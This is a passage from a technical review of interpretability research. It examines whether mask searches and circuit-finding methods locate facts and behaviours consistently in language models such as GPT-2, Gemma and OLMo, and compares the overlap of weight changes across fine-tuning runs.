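The three fact sets are also similar, since every fact in them has the form "X is a kind of Y". Dai and colleagues found that facts with the same relation share many more neurons than facts with different relations, so some of the shared weights may help the model complete any statement of this kind. There might be less overlap between, for example, the subnetworks for facts about categories and those for facts about capital cities.

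The comparison is incomplete, though, because the searches for different facts shared a seed and so probably received similar noise, which could have pushed their masks towards the same weights. To separate the effect of the seed from that of the facts, one would also need to measure the overlap between masks that differ in both seed and fact.

| | Same seed | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Same facts | Same search | 3.7% |
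| Different facts | 3.56% | Not reported |

If the missing figure were also about 3.5%, the overlap would come from something common to all the searches, and neither the facts nor the seed would matter much. If it were close to chance, the facts and the seed would each produce some overlap, and most of the 3.7% would reflect the facts. Calculating the figure would not require any new searches, because the three fact sets and three seeds give nine masks, and 18 of the 36 possible pairs differ in both facts and seed.

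Bayazit and colleagues report no comparison of neuron masks between different facts, so the overlap of 34% to 44% could reflect the facts, the "is a" relation or the model's general ability to complete sentences.

### Earlier mask searches

Bayazit and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, for the finding that the subnetworks found by a mask search can vary widely between seeds. Their masking technique comes from the same paper. According to Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) in *Break It Down*, that paper also found different subnetworks for addition and multiplication in a network trained on both.

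Lepori and colleagues used a similar approach to look for the parts of a combined rule. They trained image networks to pick the odd one out of four pictures. For example, the other three might each show one shape inside another and touching it. They then searched for one subnetwork that detects "inside" and another that detects "touching". For language, they trained a small, four-layer version of BERT on sentences that follow or break rules of grammatical agreement. They ran the mask search three times for each part of the rule in each trained model.

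In one network with clearly separate subnetworks for the two parts of its task, masks for the same part overlapped relatively strongly and masks for different parts overlapped little. A mask search can therefore produce function-specific overlap, at least in a network trained on such a narrow task. In GPT-2, masks for the same facts overlap no more than masks for different facts. Facts that all say what kind of thing something is may be harder to separate. Lepori and colleagues also learned the masks deterministically, without the random noise that Bayazit and colleagues add to each score, which may have made repeated searches more consistent.

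They also compared language models that started from pretrained weights with models trained from scratch. Pretraining made the subnetworks more clearly separate, and the search results seemed to vary less between seeds. They saw no such benefit in the image networks.

The steadier results are for the masks' effect, measured by how much better the model performs on one part of the rule than on the other. They do not show that the masks contained the same weights. In GPT-2, which is also a pretrained model, three searches can each suppress the same facts with masks that overlap little.

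### The same heads but different weights

At the coarser level of layers and attention heads, the masks in GPT-2 small look much more alike. Bayazit and colleagues found that they were densest in layers 7 and 12, the first and last of the layers they searched, and especially in attention. Head 10 in layer 7 and heads 1 and 9 in layer 12 stood out across all three fact sets and all three seeds.

The searches also agreed on which of a head's weights matter most. Each head has query and key tables, which determine which words it reads from, and a value table, which determines what information it takes from them. The value tables were consistently the densest of the three. This may mean that the masks interfere more with what information a head takes than with which words it reads from.

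Two searches can concentrate on the same heads but select different weights within them, because a head in GPT-2 small has nearly 200,000 weights. If each search selects a random 10% of one head's weights, both masks will be much denser there than the average of 1.2%, but their expected overlap within the head is only about 5%.

The exact choice of weights might also not matter much, because each number in a head's value output is a sum of 768 products, each of one weight and one input. A search can change that number by a given amount by removing many different combinations of weights. If several combinations suppress the target facts equally well and do equally little harm elsewhere, the losses don't favour any of them, and noise would determine which one the search selects. The searches would then be disabling the same mechanism in different ways, but the overlap figures alone cannot confirm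 that.

The same heads recur for all three sets, so they are no better evidence than the shared weights of where a particular fact is stored. They may process "is a" sentences in general, or pass on information needed at the last word of the prompt. Layer 7 is also the lowest layer that the search could change, so its high density may partly result from that limit.

### Consistency and specificity in larger models

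Coarse parts of the network thus recur from search to search but are not specific to the facts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found a similar trade-off in five models with between 2.6 and 4 billion weights. It tested whether the same parts matter for different examples of one task, and whether they matter more for that task than for others. It did not repeat a search with different seeds.

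The six tasks are two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, choosing the right name to complete a sentence, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and two sets of school science questions. The science questions come closest to testing factual knowledge. For every example, Li and Subramani compare the original prompt with an altered version that has a different answer. They estimate how much each part of the model contributes to the right answer and keep the top 10% as the circuit for that example. A part belongs to the circuit for the whole task if it is in the circuits of at least half of 1,000 examples.

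They do this at two levels of detail. At the coarse level, the parts are attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks (the feed-forward part of one layer), and a model has between 234 and 1,188 of them. At the fine level, the parts are single feed-forward neurons, and a model has between about 229,000 and 350,000.

Li and Subramani measure consistency by reuse, the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set the parts in a task's circuit to zero and record how much accuracy falls on that task. The specificity gap is this fall minus the average fall on the same task when they remove the circuits of the other five tasks instead. A gap near zero means a task's own circuit matters no more to it than the other tasks' circuits do on average. They repeat everything with two methods of estimating contributions, EAP-IG and RelP.

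| | Method | Heads and feed-forward blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, in percentage points | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| Average specificity gap, in percentage points | RelP | 5.4 | 26.8 |

The coarse circuits are therefore consistent but barely specific, and the opposite is true of the neuron circuits. Reuse falls as parts are required to recur in more examples. If a part must appear in every example, average reuse at the coarse level drops to 38.5% with EAP-IG. Neuron reuse is practically zero once a neuron must appear in 85% of the examples. The 3.9% neuron reuse at the original threshold is still more than chance would produce, because if each example selected a random tenth of the neurons, essentially none would appear in half of 1,000 examples.

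The overlap between tasks explains the lack of specificity. With EAP-IG, the coarse circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 56%, compared with about 5% for random circuits that each contain a tenth of the model's parts. Neuron circuits overlapped by at most 19%, except for the two sets of science questions, which overlapped by 35% to 56%.

In some cases, the coarse circuits could hardly have turned out differently. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, has 26 feed-forward blocks and 208 attention heads, and a circuit for one example contains about 24 parts. With EAP-IG, nearly all of those parts were feed-forward blocks, whatever the task. Each block contains 9,216 neurons, so almost every block would be expected to contribute something to every example. The circuits in this model are highly consistent mostly because the method ranks large parts above small ones.

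Attention heads recurred less often across tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, of which 14 were feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads directed most of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, which carries no information about the task. The other two read from the relevant parts of the text in several tasks, such as the digits in a sum or the labels of the possible answers.

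The neuron results also have exceptions. Removing the neuron circuit for the name task did not change accuracy on that task, even though its neurons each appeared in at least half of the examples. Recurrence alone is therefore not evidence that the model needs a part. The overall contrast still held when Li and Subramani replaced each part's output with an average value instead of zero, with an EAP-IG specificity gap of 1.6 points at the coarse level and 36.1 points for neurons.

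In both studies, the larger unit recurs more and is less specific. Bayazit and colleagues compare neurons with single weights in GPT-2, where neuron masks are more consistent and less specific. Li and Subramani compare neurons with a much larger unit, so their results for neurons only seem to contradict those from GPT-2. The two studies also measure different kinds of recurrence. Low reuse means that individual examples rely on different neurons, but a second search over another 1,000 examples might well find nearly the same circuit for the task.

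Using features instead of neurons did not remove the trade-off. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature stands for one concept, unlike neurons that take part in several. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% for heads and blocks on every task. Most of the improvement came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Features were about as specific as neurons.

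The method used to find a circuit mattered more than the task in one comparison. Coarse circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP for the same task overlapped by 23% on average, while those found by EAP-IG for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. At the neuron level, the two methods' circuits overlapped by 16%. As with the masks for different facts in GPT-2, circuits meant to explain different behaviours can overlap because of how researchers searched for them.

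## What random changes to the weights and further training show

When three searches suppress the same facts with masks that share few weights, each mask might be suppressing them by accident. Removing half a million weights could disrupt the model's answers to a dozen prompts even if those weights had no particular role in storing the facts. Bayazit and colleagues call such a subnetwork spurious, and they tested for it by making further random changes to the model after removing the subnetwork.

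### Removing more weights and restoring some

The researchers started from GPT-2 small with a critical subnetwork removed. In one test, they removed more weights at random, in steps of 0.5% of the searched weights (about 210,000 per step). In the other, they restored random weights from the subnetwork in steps of 0.1% of the searched weights, so a typical subnetwork would be fully restored after about a dozen steps. They used five random seeds and repeated both tests on models with a random subnetwork of equal size removed instead.

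The researchers reasoned that an accidental effect should be easy to disturb. If a subnetwork is spurious, removing more weights at random should restore the target facts. If its weights do express the facts, perplexity on those facts should stay high or rise further. Small further removals did not significantly restore the facts, and the researchers conclude that the subnetworks have meaningful structure.

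The results were different for the control facts and Wikipedia text. As expected, perplexity on both rose as the researchers removed more weights. But when they restored weights, perplexity rose further before it fell. It had to fall eventually, because restoring every weight restores the original model. The initial rise is more surprising, since it means that the model did worse on the control data with part of the subnetwork missing than with all of it missing.

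Bayazit and colleagues explain this as slight overfitting to the control data. The search trained each mask to keep the model's behavior on that data unchanged, so the mask works best as a whole, and restoring random parts of it changes that behavior. They don't think the mask is overfitted to suppressing the target facts.

If they are right, a mask may include weights that don't hold the target facts and are removed only to offset the side effects of removing others. Suppose removing weight A lowers the score of the right answer to a control fact by 2, and removing weight B raises it by 2. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so the search may select B even if it has nothing to do with the target facts. Restoring B alone would then lower the control fact's score. This fits the earlier finding that masks are much smaller when the search doesn't take control facts into account.

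### Whether an arbitrary mask could pass

The conclusion from removing more weights depends on accidentally suppressed facts coming back, which is doubtful. Suppose a mask suppresses a fact because it leaves 1,000 other weights pushing the model, unopposed, towards wrong words. Removing a random 0.5% of the remaining weights would remove about five of the 1,000, and the push would be almost as strong as before. Random removal would damage the rest of the model long before it removed most of the 1,000.

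Once a mask has damaged a model's recall of facts, further random changes to the weights are unlikely to restore it, whether the mask removed weights that store those facts or weights the model needs more generally. Almost any harmful mask would therefore be expected to pass this test, so passing is weak evidence that a mask is not arbitrary.

The comparison with random subnetworks doesn't solve the problem, because removing those subnetworks had barely suppressed the target facts. Further removal therefore had almost nothing to undo.

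Random changes can also improve a model. *Neural Thickets* (2026), by Gan and Isola, found that adding small random numbers to the weights of a large pretrained model often improves it on a particular task. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated this with 300 random changes to each of 18 models. For each model, it kept the 20 changes that scored best on one set of questions and retested them on another. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at least one of the 20 changes still helped in 12 of the models, and on average a fifth did.

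These gains may have little to do with what the weights store. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, left the weights unchanged and added random numbers to a model's scores for possible next tokens. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as changing all the weights. They also found that small changes to the weights act mainly by shifting those scores.

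So even if a target fact had returned in the test by Bayazit and colleagues, the subnetwork would not necessarily have been spurious. A random change that made "communication" more likely after every prompt would also lower the perplexity of "A message is a type of communication". If the fact did not return, that would be just as hard to interpret. *Neural Thickets* describes a regime, in a small network trained to continue simple curves, where small random changes barely affect the output and good solutions lie far away. A suppressed fact could be in the same position, and five random sequences would then be very unlikely to recover it.

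### Tests that would say more

A better control would suppress the target facts as strongly as the trained mask does. Researchers could remove random weights until perplexity on the facts rose by the same amount, although this would also damage much else. They could also use the masks that Bayazit and colleagues trained without control facts, which suppress the target facts strongly but are clearly not specific to them. If the target facts also stay suppressed when more weights are removed from these control models, the test cannot distinguish a specific mask from general damage.

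One can also add noise to the masked weights instead of setting them to zero. Zeroing changes each weight by its own size, whereas noise can be equally strong for every weight and increased gradually. If the masked weights hold the target facts, increasing the noise there should impair recall of those facts sooner than the same noise in other weights of the same layers.

Restoring chosen weights would also be more informative than restoring random ones. The masks are densest in a few attention heads, so researchers could restore one head at a time, or restore only the weights that all three searches selected. If restoring a small group of weights recovered most of the model's lost confidence in the facts, the effect would be concentrated in that group. If recovery depended only on how many weights were restored, the mask's effect would look more like diffuse damage.

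### Fine-tuning after the subnetwork is removed

Bayazit and colleagues also tested whether a damaged model could still learn a task that needs the missing facts. They used CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions that each have five possible answers. Many of the questions are based on ConceptNet facts. They could match 363 of the 1,221 test questions to a ConceptNet relation and a one-token answer. They searched for a subnetwork critical for the facts behind those 363 questions, removed it from GPT-2 small and fine-tuned what remained on the benchmark's training questions.

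They fine-tuned in three ways. Head tuning keeps the model fixed and trains only a new output layer that chooses among the answers. LoRA also keeps the original weights fixed but trains small added matrices in each layer. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, including those the mask set to zero. The table shows the average change in accuracy on the 363 questions over three seeds, in percentage points.

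| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy of the intact model | Random mask | Neuron mask | Weight mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head tuning | 37.2% | −3.2 | −6.6 | −14.4 |
| LoRA | 48.7% | −1.8 | +1.3 | −4.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 42.8% | +2.4 | +1.5 | −3.6 |

With head tuning, the weight mask left accuracy at about 23%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell 11.2 points more than with a random mask, which is strong evidence that the weight mask removed something needed to answer these questions. With LoRA, the two masks differed by only 2.2 points, or about eight questions. An accuracy near 50% on 363 questions has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so this difference could easily be chance.

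Full fine-tuning gave a larger difference of 6.0 points, but accuracy on the whole test set fell by 5.1 points, more than on the 363 relevant questions. Accuracy on the other 858 questions must therefore have fallen by about 5.8 points. Some of them may depend on the same facts, since the researchers could not match every question to a relation, but the result is not clear evidence of a loss specific to those facts.

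To check specificity more directly, the researchers split the 363 questions into two random halves that shared no facts and trained a mask for each. These are the changes with head tuning, in percentage points.

| Mask removed | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for the first half | −15.1 | −7.0 |
| Random, same size as the first-half mask | −1.8 | −8.0 |
| Trained for the second half | −7.3 | −9.9 |
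| Random, same size as the second-half mask | −2.3 | −6.2 |

Across all three ways of fine-tuning, accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points more on the half of the questions a mask was trained for than on the other half. The researchers take this as evidence that the loss is specific to the removed knowledge. Results on the first half support this well, but those on the second do not, because accuracy there fell 9.9 points with its own mask and 8.0 with one of the random masks. Each half has only about 180 questions, so that two-point difference is three or four questions.

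The neuron masks reduced accuracy only with head tuning. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that with LoRA and full fine-tuning, the model either still had access to the facts or recovered them during fine-tuning. This could also explain why the weight masks reduced accuracy less with those two methods, since both let the model learn new ways to produce an answer.

### Relearning what was removed

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tracked such a recovery inside models fine-tuned to find the names of people, places and organizations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how much their responses to place names differed from their responses to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the model on the same task.

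Pruning neurons from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, lowered its F1 score from 0.937 to 0.034. F1 combines how many names a model finds with how many of its answers are right, on a scale from 0 to 1. After two passes through the training data, the score was back at 0.915, but the share of neurons that responded strongly to place names had fallen from 22% to 9% in the last layer and risen from 14% to 20% in layer 4. The percentages after retraining count only the neurons that remained after pruning.

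Pruning caused some of this shift by removing many of the most responsive neurons from the last layer. But retraining also changed what individual neurons responded to. One neuron that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond most strongly to "Maltese" and "Palestinian", and later also to "Malaysian". Neurons that took over the concept tended to have responded to similar words before, though Lo and colleagues caution that the relationship is loose.

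Place names are a broad category rather than a single fact such as the capital of Malta. Removing the place-name neurons lowered DistilBERT's score about as much for names of all kinds as for place names. In DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, removing the place-name neurons lowered F1 from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The neurons that responded most to place names were evidently not the ones this model's performance depended on most.

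The retraining data also contained many labelled place names, so the model could have learned the concept again from them. Its quick recovery is therefore not evidence that a second copy had survived. The recovery does show that the same ability can return distributed differently across the layers. A model that regains a fact after further training may no longer depend on the weights that an earlier search found.

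### Small errors in every weight

Developers often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory, which changes all the weights slightly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how three common quantization methods affect factual recall in *Through a Compressed Lens*. Recall usually fell modestly, and smaller models lost more than larger ones in the same family. Lower precision did not always reduce recall further, and quantization occasionally improved it.

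A small error in every weight may do so little harm because the errors partly cancel. Suppose a neuron adds up 768 contributions of +1, for a total of 768. If each contribution also has a random error of +1 or −1, the errors typically add up to only about 28, the square root of 768, in either direction. A trained mask can do far more harm by removing contributions that all have the same sign.

Resistance to such errors doesn't show where a fact is stored. The errors would cancel equally well whether the 768 contributions all fed one neuron or were spread over a layer.

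### Loss curvature and facts

Some changes to a model's weights affect its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, far more than others of the same size. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to many weights at once. It has high curvature if the loss rises steeply as the weights move either way along it, and it is flat if the loss hardly changes. Near a point where the loss is lowest, moving the weights a small distance ε in direction v raises the loss by about ½ε²vᵀHv, where H is a table that describes how the slope of the loss changes and vᵀHv is the curvature.

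For a single memorized passage, the loss has very high curvature in some directions, because a small change to the right weights stops the model from reciting it. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that when curvature is averaged over many texts, directions that hold details few texts need look flat, while directions that support shared abilities have high curvature. For example, if one of 1,000 passages depends on a direction with a curvature of 100 and the others don't use it at all, that direction's average curvature is 0.1. A direction with a curvature of only 1 for every passage has an average of 1.

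Merullo and colleagues used this to edit OLMo-2 7B, a model with about seven billion weights and public training data. They wrote each feed-forward weight table W as a sum of simple tables:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The directions vⱼ come from the inputs to the table, and the directions uᵢ come from how the loss changes with the table's outputs. Each pair of directions (uᵢ, vⱼ) has an estimated average curvature. In three of the later layers, the researchers kept the pairs with the highest curvature, enough to account for 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest.

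The edited model recited only 3.4% of memorized training passages exactly, down from 99.9%. Its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Its accuracy was 95% to 106% of the original on logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on factual questions it had to answer from memory. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8%. When the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page, accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 72.0%. The edit therefore harmed the model's recall of facts more than its ability to answer questions about them.

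Common facts survived better than rare ones. Accuracy on relations such as a country's largest city changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. The ranking of relations by frequency is approximate, because it comes from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) suggests a possible reason. It found that larger models recall scholarly references better, as do models in general when the topic is more common in the training data, and it explains this in terms of signal and noise. If a rare fact has a weak signal, less damage would be needed before the right answer is no longer ranked first. But the paper compared models and did not test the effect of damaging them.

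The edit also shows that the averages researchers use to check for side effects can hide the loss of specific facts. Average perplexity rose only modestly, yet the model lost most of its answers about chief executives. Bayazit and colleagues measured side effects on WordNet facts by averaging over 50 held-out control facts, and they also tested on Wikipedia text. Their masks could have erased some rare facts without changing those averages much.

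BalancedSubnet, an earlier method, trains a mask over individual weights to stop a model from reciting chosen passages. It reduced exact recitation to 6.0% on other passages from the same source, but only to 60.0% on historical quotations. The curvature edit reduced it to 16.1% on the quotations without using a list of texts to suppress, although Merullo and colleagues did use memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. A mask trained on particular examples may therefore miss much other text that the model has memorized in the same way.

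Each component that the edit removes is a pattern across a whole weight table, so it usually involves a little of almost every weight. If a fact depends on such patterns, no list of zeros and ones can isolate them exactly. This would help explain why repeated searches find subnetworks that overlap so little, but Merullo and colleagues did not test it. They also don't claim to have erased memories completely, and they expect some to resurface after further training.

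Curvature may be a better measure of memorization for groups of items than for single items. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured a related quantity in image-generating models by changing the input instead of the weights. This quantity tracked memorization overall but not how often a model copied a particular image.

### Robust facts and stable locations

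How much damage a fact survives is a separate question from whether it is always stored in the same place. A fact that depends on one neuron with hundreds of incoming weights could withstand small errors in all of them, and every search might still select that neuron. A fact that depends on a long chain of steps would be fragile, and three searches could each break the chain at a different step.

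Merullo and colleagues measured fragility. To test stability with their method, researchers would need to edit several models trained with different seeds, after checking that each knows the same facts. If every model lost facts about chief executives first, those facts would be consistently fragile, but the models might still store them in different parts of the network.

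## Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained weights

When two training runs start from the same pretrained model, neuron 500 in layer 3 has the same incoming and outgoing weights in both. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so this correspondence between neurons holds. Researchers can therefore compare the two runs position by position, without first matching neurons as they must for models trained from scratch. Their results for weights, neurons and attention heads range from weak agreement to near identity.

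### Weights that reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* reports that reinforcement learning changed only 4% to 32% of the weights in a range of public models, while supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given texts, changed 85% to 94%. The paper counts direct preference optimization (DPO) as reinforcement learning, although DPO learns from ready-made pairs of better and worse answers.

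The researchers trained a model with eight billion weights twice on the same preference data, with different seeds and apparently with DPO. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. The one-sided overlap, the share of one run's changed weights that the other run also changed, was 60.5% in one direction and 60.6% in the other. If each run had changed a random set of weights of the same size, the overlap would have been about 36.7%, the share of all weights that each run changed.

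The Jaccard figures in the table are calculated from the paper's one-sided overlaps. For two sets of equal size with a one-sided overlap of o, the Jaccard overlap is o / (2 − o), so a one-sided overlap of 60.5% corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of about 43%, compared with about 22% by chance. The researchers also compared runs with different training data, and runs that differed in seed, data and algorithm together.

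| What differed | Weights changed in each run | One-sided overlap | One-sided, by chance | Jaccard | Jaccard, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 36.7%, 36.7% | 60.5%, 60.6% | 36.7%, 36.7% | 43% | 22% |
| Data | 36.7%, 14.6% | 26.7%, 67.1% | 14.6%, 36.7% | 24% | 12% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9%, 23.0% | 59.1%, 33.2% | 23.0%, 12.9% | 27% | 9% |

One-sided overlap is hard to interpret when the sets differ in size. In the data comparison, the overlap is 26.7% in one direction and 67.1% in the other, mainly because one run changed two and a half times as many weights. A fairer comparison rescales the smaller set's overlap so that chance is 0% and complete overlap is 100%. The rescaled overlap is 38% when only the seed differs, 48% when the data differ and 47% when everything differs.

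Changing the data and the algorithm did not bring the agreement closer to chance, which suggests that most of it comes from the shared starting model. But the evidence is thin, because each comparison used only one pair of runs and the last comparison used a different starting model from the other two.

### Rounding and the starting weights

Most weights that appear unchanged did receive updates during training. The models store their weights in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits, so small updates can be lost to rounding. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each training step, yet about 99% kept the same value after rounding. A typical step in their runs was about 0.000003, but a weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008,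 or 26 times as far, before its rounded value changes.

Training usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small steps can add up until a weight crosses the threshold. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a finding that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that it also largely disappears with a higher learning rate, which makes each step larger.

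The share of weights that count as changed depends on how researchers define a change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks* ignores differences of up to 0.00001. By that rule, fine-tuning changed 4% of the weights in one of its models, but with a tolerance of 0.00000001 the figure is 28%. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that 46% of the weights had changed in DeepScaleR, a public model, while Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, counted 23% with the 0.00001 threshold.

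Rounding can also make two runs overlap. A small weight needs a smaller update than a large one to change its rounded value, and both runs start with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights were overrepresented among those that changed. Suppose the smaller half of the weights each have a 60% chance of changing and the larger half a 13% chance. If two runs changed weights independently at these rates, their one-sided overlap would be about 52%, although each run would change only 36.5% of the weights. Some of the difference between 36.7% and 60.5% may therefore reflect the size of the weights rather than what the two runs learned.

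*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks* repeated a DPO run but trained only the weights that had changed the first time. The new model did as well as or better than the first on every test, so training the other weights was unnecessary. All its weights ended within 0.0001 of their values in the first run, but this tolerance is too loose to show that small weights matched exactly. Below about 0.016, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are less than 0.0001 apart, so a weight of that size could differ by a full rounding step and still count as identical.

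Zhu and colleagues compared which weights changed in five public models, all trained from the same model with 1.5 billion weights but with different data and several algorithms. In the weight matrices of the 13th layer, the sets of changed weights had an average pairwise Jaccard overlap of 55% to 60%, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. If we assume that the same number of weights changed in each model, this corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, about the same as the 0.38 for two seeds. The changed weights formed stripes along certain rows or columns of each matrix.

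They then tested whether the starting weights cause this pattern. In another model, they changed the attention weight matrices in two layers without changing the function each layer computed. To do this, they reordered the attention heads in one layer and rotated some of the matrices in both, which mixes their rows or columns. After training, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the others.

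Zhu and colleagues see this as strong causal evidence that the structure of the pretrained weights steers the updates. Part of the drop follows from the renumbering alone, because if head 3 becomes head 7, any change to that head moves with it. Under either explanation, two layers with the same function can change at different positions. The overlap between ordinary runs therefore depends on their particular starting weights, and we shouldn't expect the same overlap between two models that merely behave alike.

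### The same positions but different changes

A list of changed positions doesn't show whether each weight went up or down. Suppose two runs change the same four weights, one by +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the other by +1, −1, +1 and −1. Their Jaccard overlap is 100%, but they agree on the direction for only two of the four weights, as many as expected by chance. Cosine similarity takes direction into account. It is 1 if two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated, as in this example.

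Wu and colleagues calculated the similarity between weight changes layer by layer for two pairs of models trained by reinforcement learning, each pair from the same starting model. One pair included DeepScaleR, which is also among the five models that Zhu and colleagues compared. The similarity was close to zero in nearly every layer. Training runs can therefore concentrate their changes in the same positions without making the same changes there.

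The difference affected how well models could be merged. Wu and colleagues combined the weights of two seven-billion-parameter models and tested the result on school mathematics problems. With every standard merging method, the merged model scored below the average of the two originals. Two models from supervised fine-tuning improved when merged in the same ways.

Wu and colleagues suggest that each reinforcement learning run strengthens a different shortcut for the same task. Their measurements fit this explanation, but they did not test it by removing the supposed shortcuts. The models in each pair also came from different projects, so the results do not show how similar the changes would be if only the seed differed.

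### Neurons whose activity changes most

Agreement was much higher in a study that ranked neurons by their activity. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, trained three models of about seven billion weights each to follow instructions and then to avoid harmful answers. For every feed-forward neuron, they measured how much the safety training changed its activity. They called the 20,000 neurons that changed most in each model safety neurons, which made up 3% to 6% of the model's neurons.

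To test whether these neurons matter, Chen and colleagues ran the model from before safety training but set the 20,000 neurons to the activations they had in the safety-trained model. This reproduced over 90% of the safety improvement. Doing this with the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer had no such effect.

They then repeated the whole training with five seeds. The resulting lists of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%, and the correlation between their rankings was also above 95%. Two random lists of this size would share 3% to 6% of their neurons.

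The training method probably contributed to this stability. Chen and colleagues used (IA)³, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a learned factor and leaves the original weights fixed. Training can therefore change the model in far fewer ways than if it adjusted billions of weights. They chose this method so that each neuron would keep its meaning, and they say that the effect of full fine-tuning on safety neurons is unknown.

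The score may also favour neurons that are already very active. Raising a neuron's activity from 10 to 10.1 is a 1% increase, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 is a 100% increase, but both count as a change of 0.1. The most active neurons would then rank high in every run, whatever the training was for.

Some evidence suggests that this is not the full explanation. When Chen and colleagues trained models on other preferences, the neuron rankings for safety and helpfulness were very similar, but those for reasoning and information extraction were much less so. The ranking therefore depends partly on what the model learns, though it does not cleanly separate safety from helpfulness, since about 15,000 neurons were on both lists.

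### Attention heads that survive pruning

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) studied which parts of a fine-tuned model are unnecessary. They fine-tuned BERT-base on nine language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, with five seeds per task. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and the seed set the initial values of the output layer added for each task.

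After fine-tuning, they estimated the importance of each of the 144 attention heads by how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the head's output. They removed the least important tenth of the heads together with the least important feed-forward block, then re-estimated importance and repeated the process as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original score. Once they could no longer remove both, they tried removing heads alone and then blocks alone. On one task, about half the heads remained.

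Prasanna and colleagues compared the five sets of surviving heads using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 across tasks. If half the heads survive in every run, two runs will agree on 50% of the heads by chance, and these kappa values correspond to agreement on 58% to 66%.

Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so the procedure could have removed many of them with about equal success. Small differences between runs would determine which ones it removed. The choice also affects later steps, because removing some parts makes the model rely more on others.

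The runs therefore differ mostly in heads that are easy to replace. When the researchers kept random heads and blocks instead of the selected ones and fine-tuned the model again, it mostly did as well. But some parts survived in all five runs. On most tasks, these contained 10% to 26% of the model's weights, and a model made up of them alone lost only about ten points on average.

### Agreement on a common scale

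Kappa makes the three results easier to compare, although its two-run and five-run versions are not exactly equivalent. The values for weights and neurons are calculated from the published overlaps.

| What the researchers compared | Runs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed by reinforcement learning | 2 | 0.38 |
| Safety neurons | 5 | about 0.95 |
| Attention heads that survive pruning | 5 per task | 0.15 to 0.32 |

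On this scale, the changed weights agree only slightly better than the BERT heads, despite their 60.5% overlap. The safety neurons agree more closely. Their ranking measures differences in activity in a network whose original weights stay fixed, whereas pruning selects among heads that perform almost equally well, and the count of changed weights depends on which ones cross a rounding threshold. A shared starting point makes positions comparable in all three cases, but agreement between runs also depends on what researchers measure.

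### Behaviour and facts

All these experiments concern behaviour, such as giving preferred answers, refusing harmful requests or classifying sentences. None of them involved teaching a model a fact and then looking for it in several runs. Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning a model on invented facts, such as the birthplace of a fictional person, with several seeds. They could then compare the parameter changes across runs and undo the shared ones to see whether the model loses the facts.

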